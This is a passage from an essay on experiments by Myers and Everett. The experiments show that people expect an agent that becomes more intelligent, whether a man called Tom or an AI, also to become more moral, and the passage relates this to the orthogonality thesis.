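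A more intelligent machine should be better at predicting what people will condemn, so it may be reasonable to expect it to know more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In the last experiment, 365 people read that either Tom or the AI had gone from very low intelligence to superintelligence, and said what else would change as a result. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 89 per cent of those who read about the AI expected its moral understanding to improve, and about 82 per cent expected it to become more motivated to act morally. The figures for Tom were almost the same. Participants also expected both to become more dangerous, so they weren't just attributing every good quality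 to an intelligent agent.

People also infer intelligence from morality. In another of the experiments, Tom's intelligence ratings rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale when participants read that he had become more moral, while his morality ratings rose by less than a quarter of a point when they read that he had become more intelligent.

It may be reasonable to expect more intelligent human beings to have better goals. The Swedish records show that men with higher test scores give more to charity. But the participants' definition of intelligence did not include anything about an agent's goals, and they still expected better ones. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the truth of the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on what the public believes. Their results are a reason to be careful with the feeling that a wicked person must be stupid in some way. A philosopher who is certain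 that the coherent Caligula has made a mistake may have noticed something about reason, or may be judging him less intelligent because he is immoral, as the participants did with an immoral Tom.
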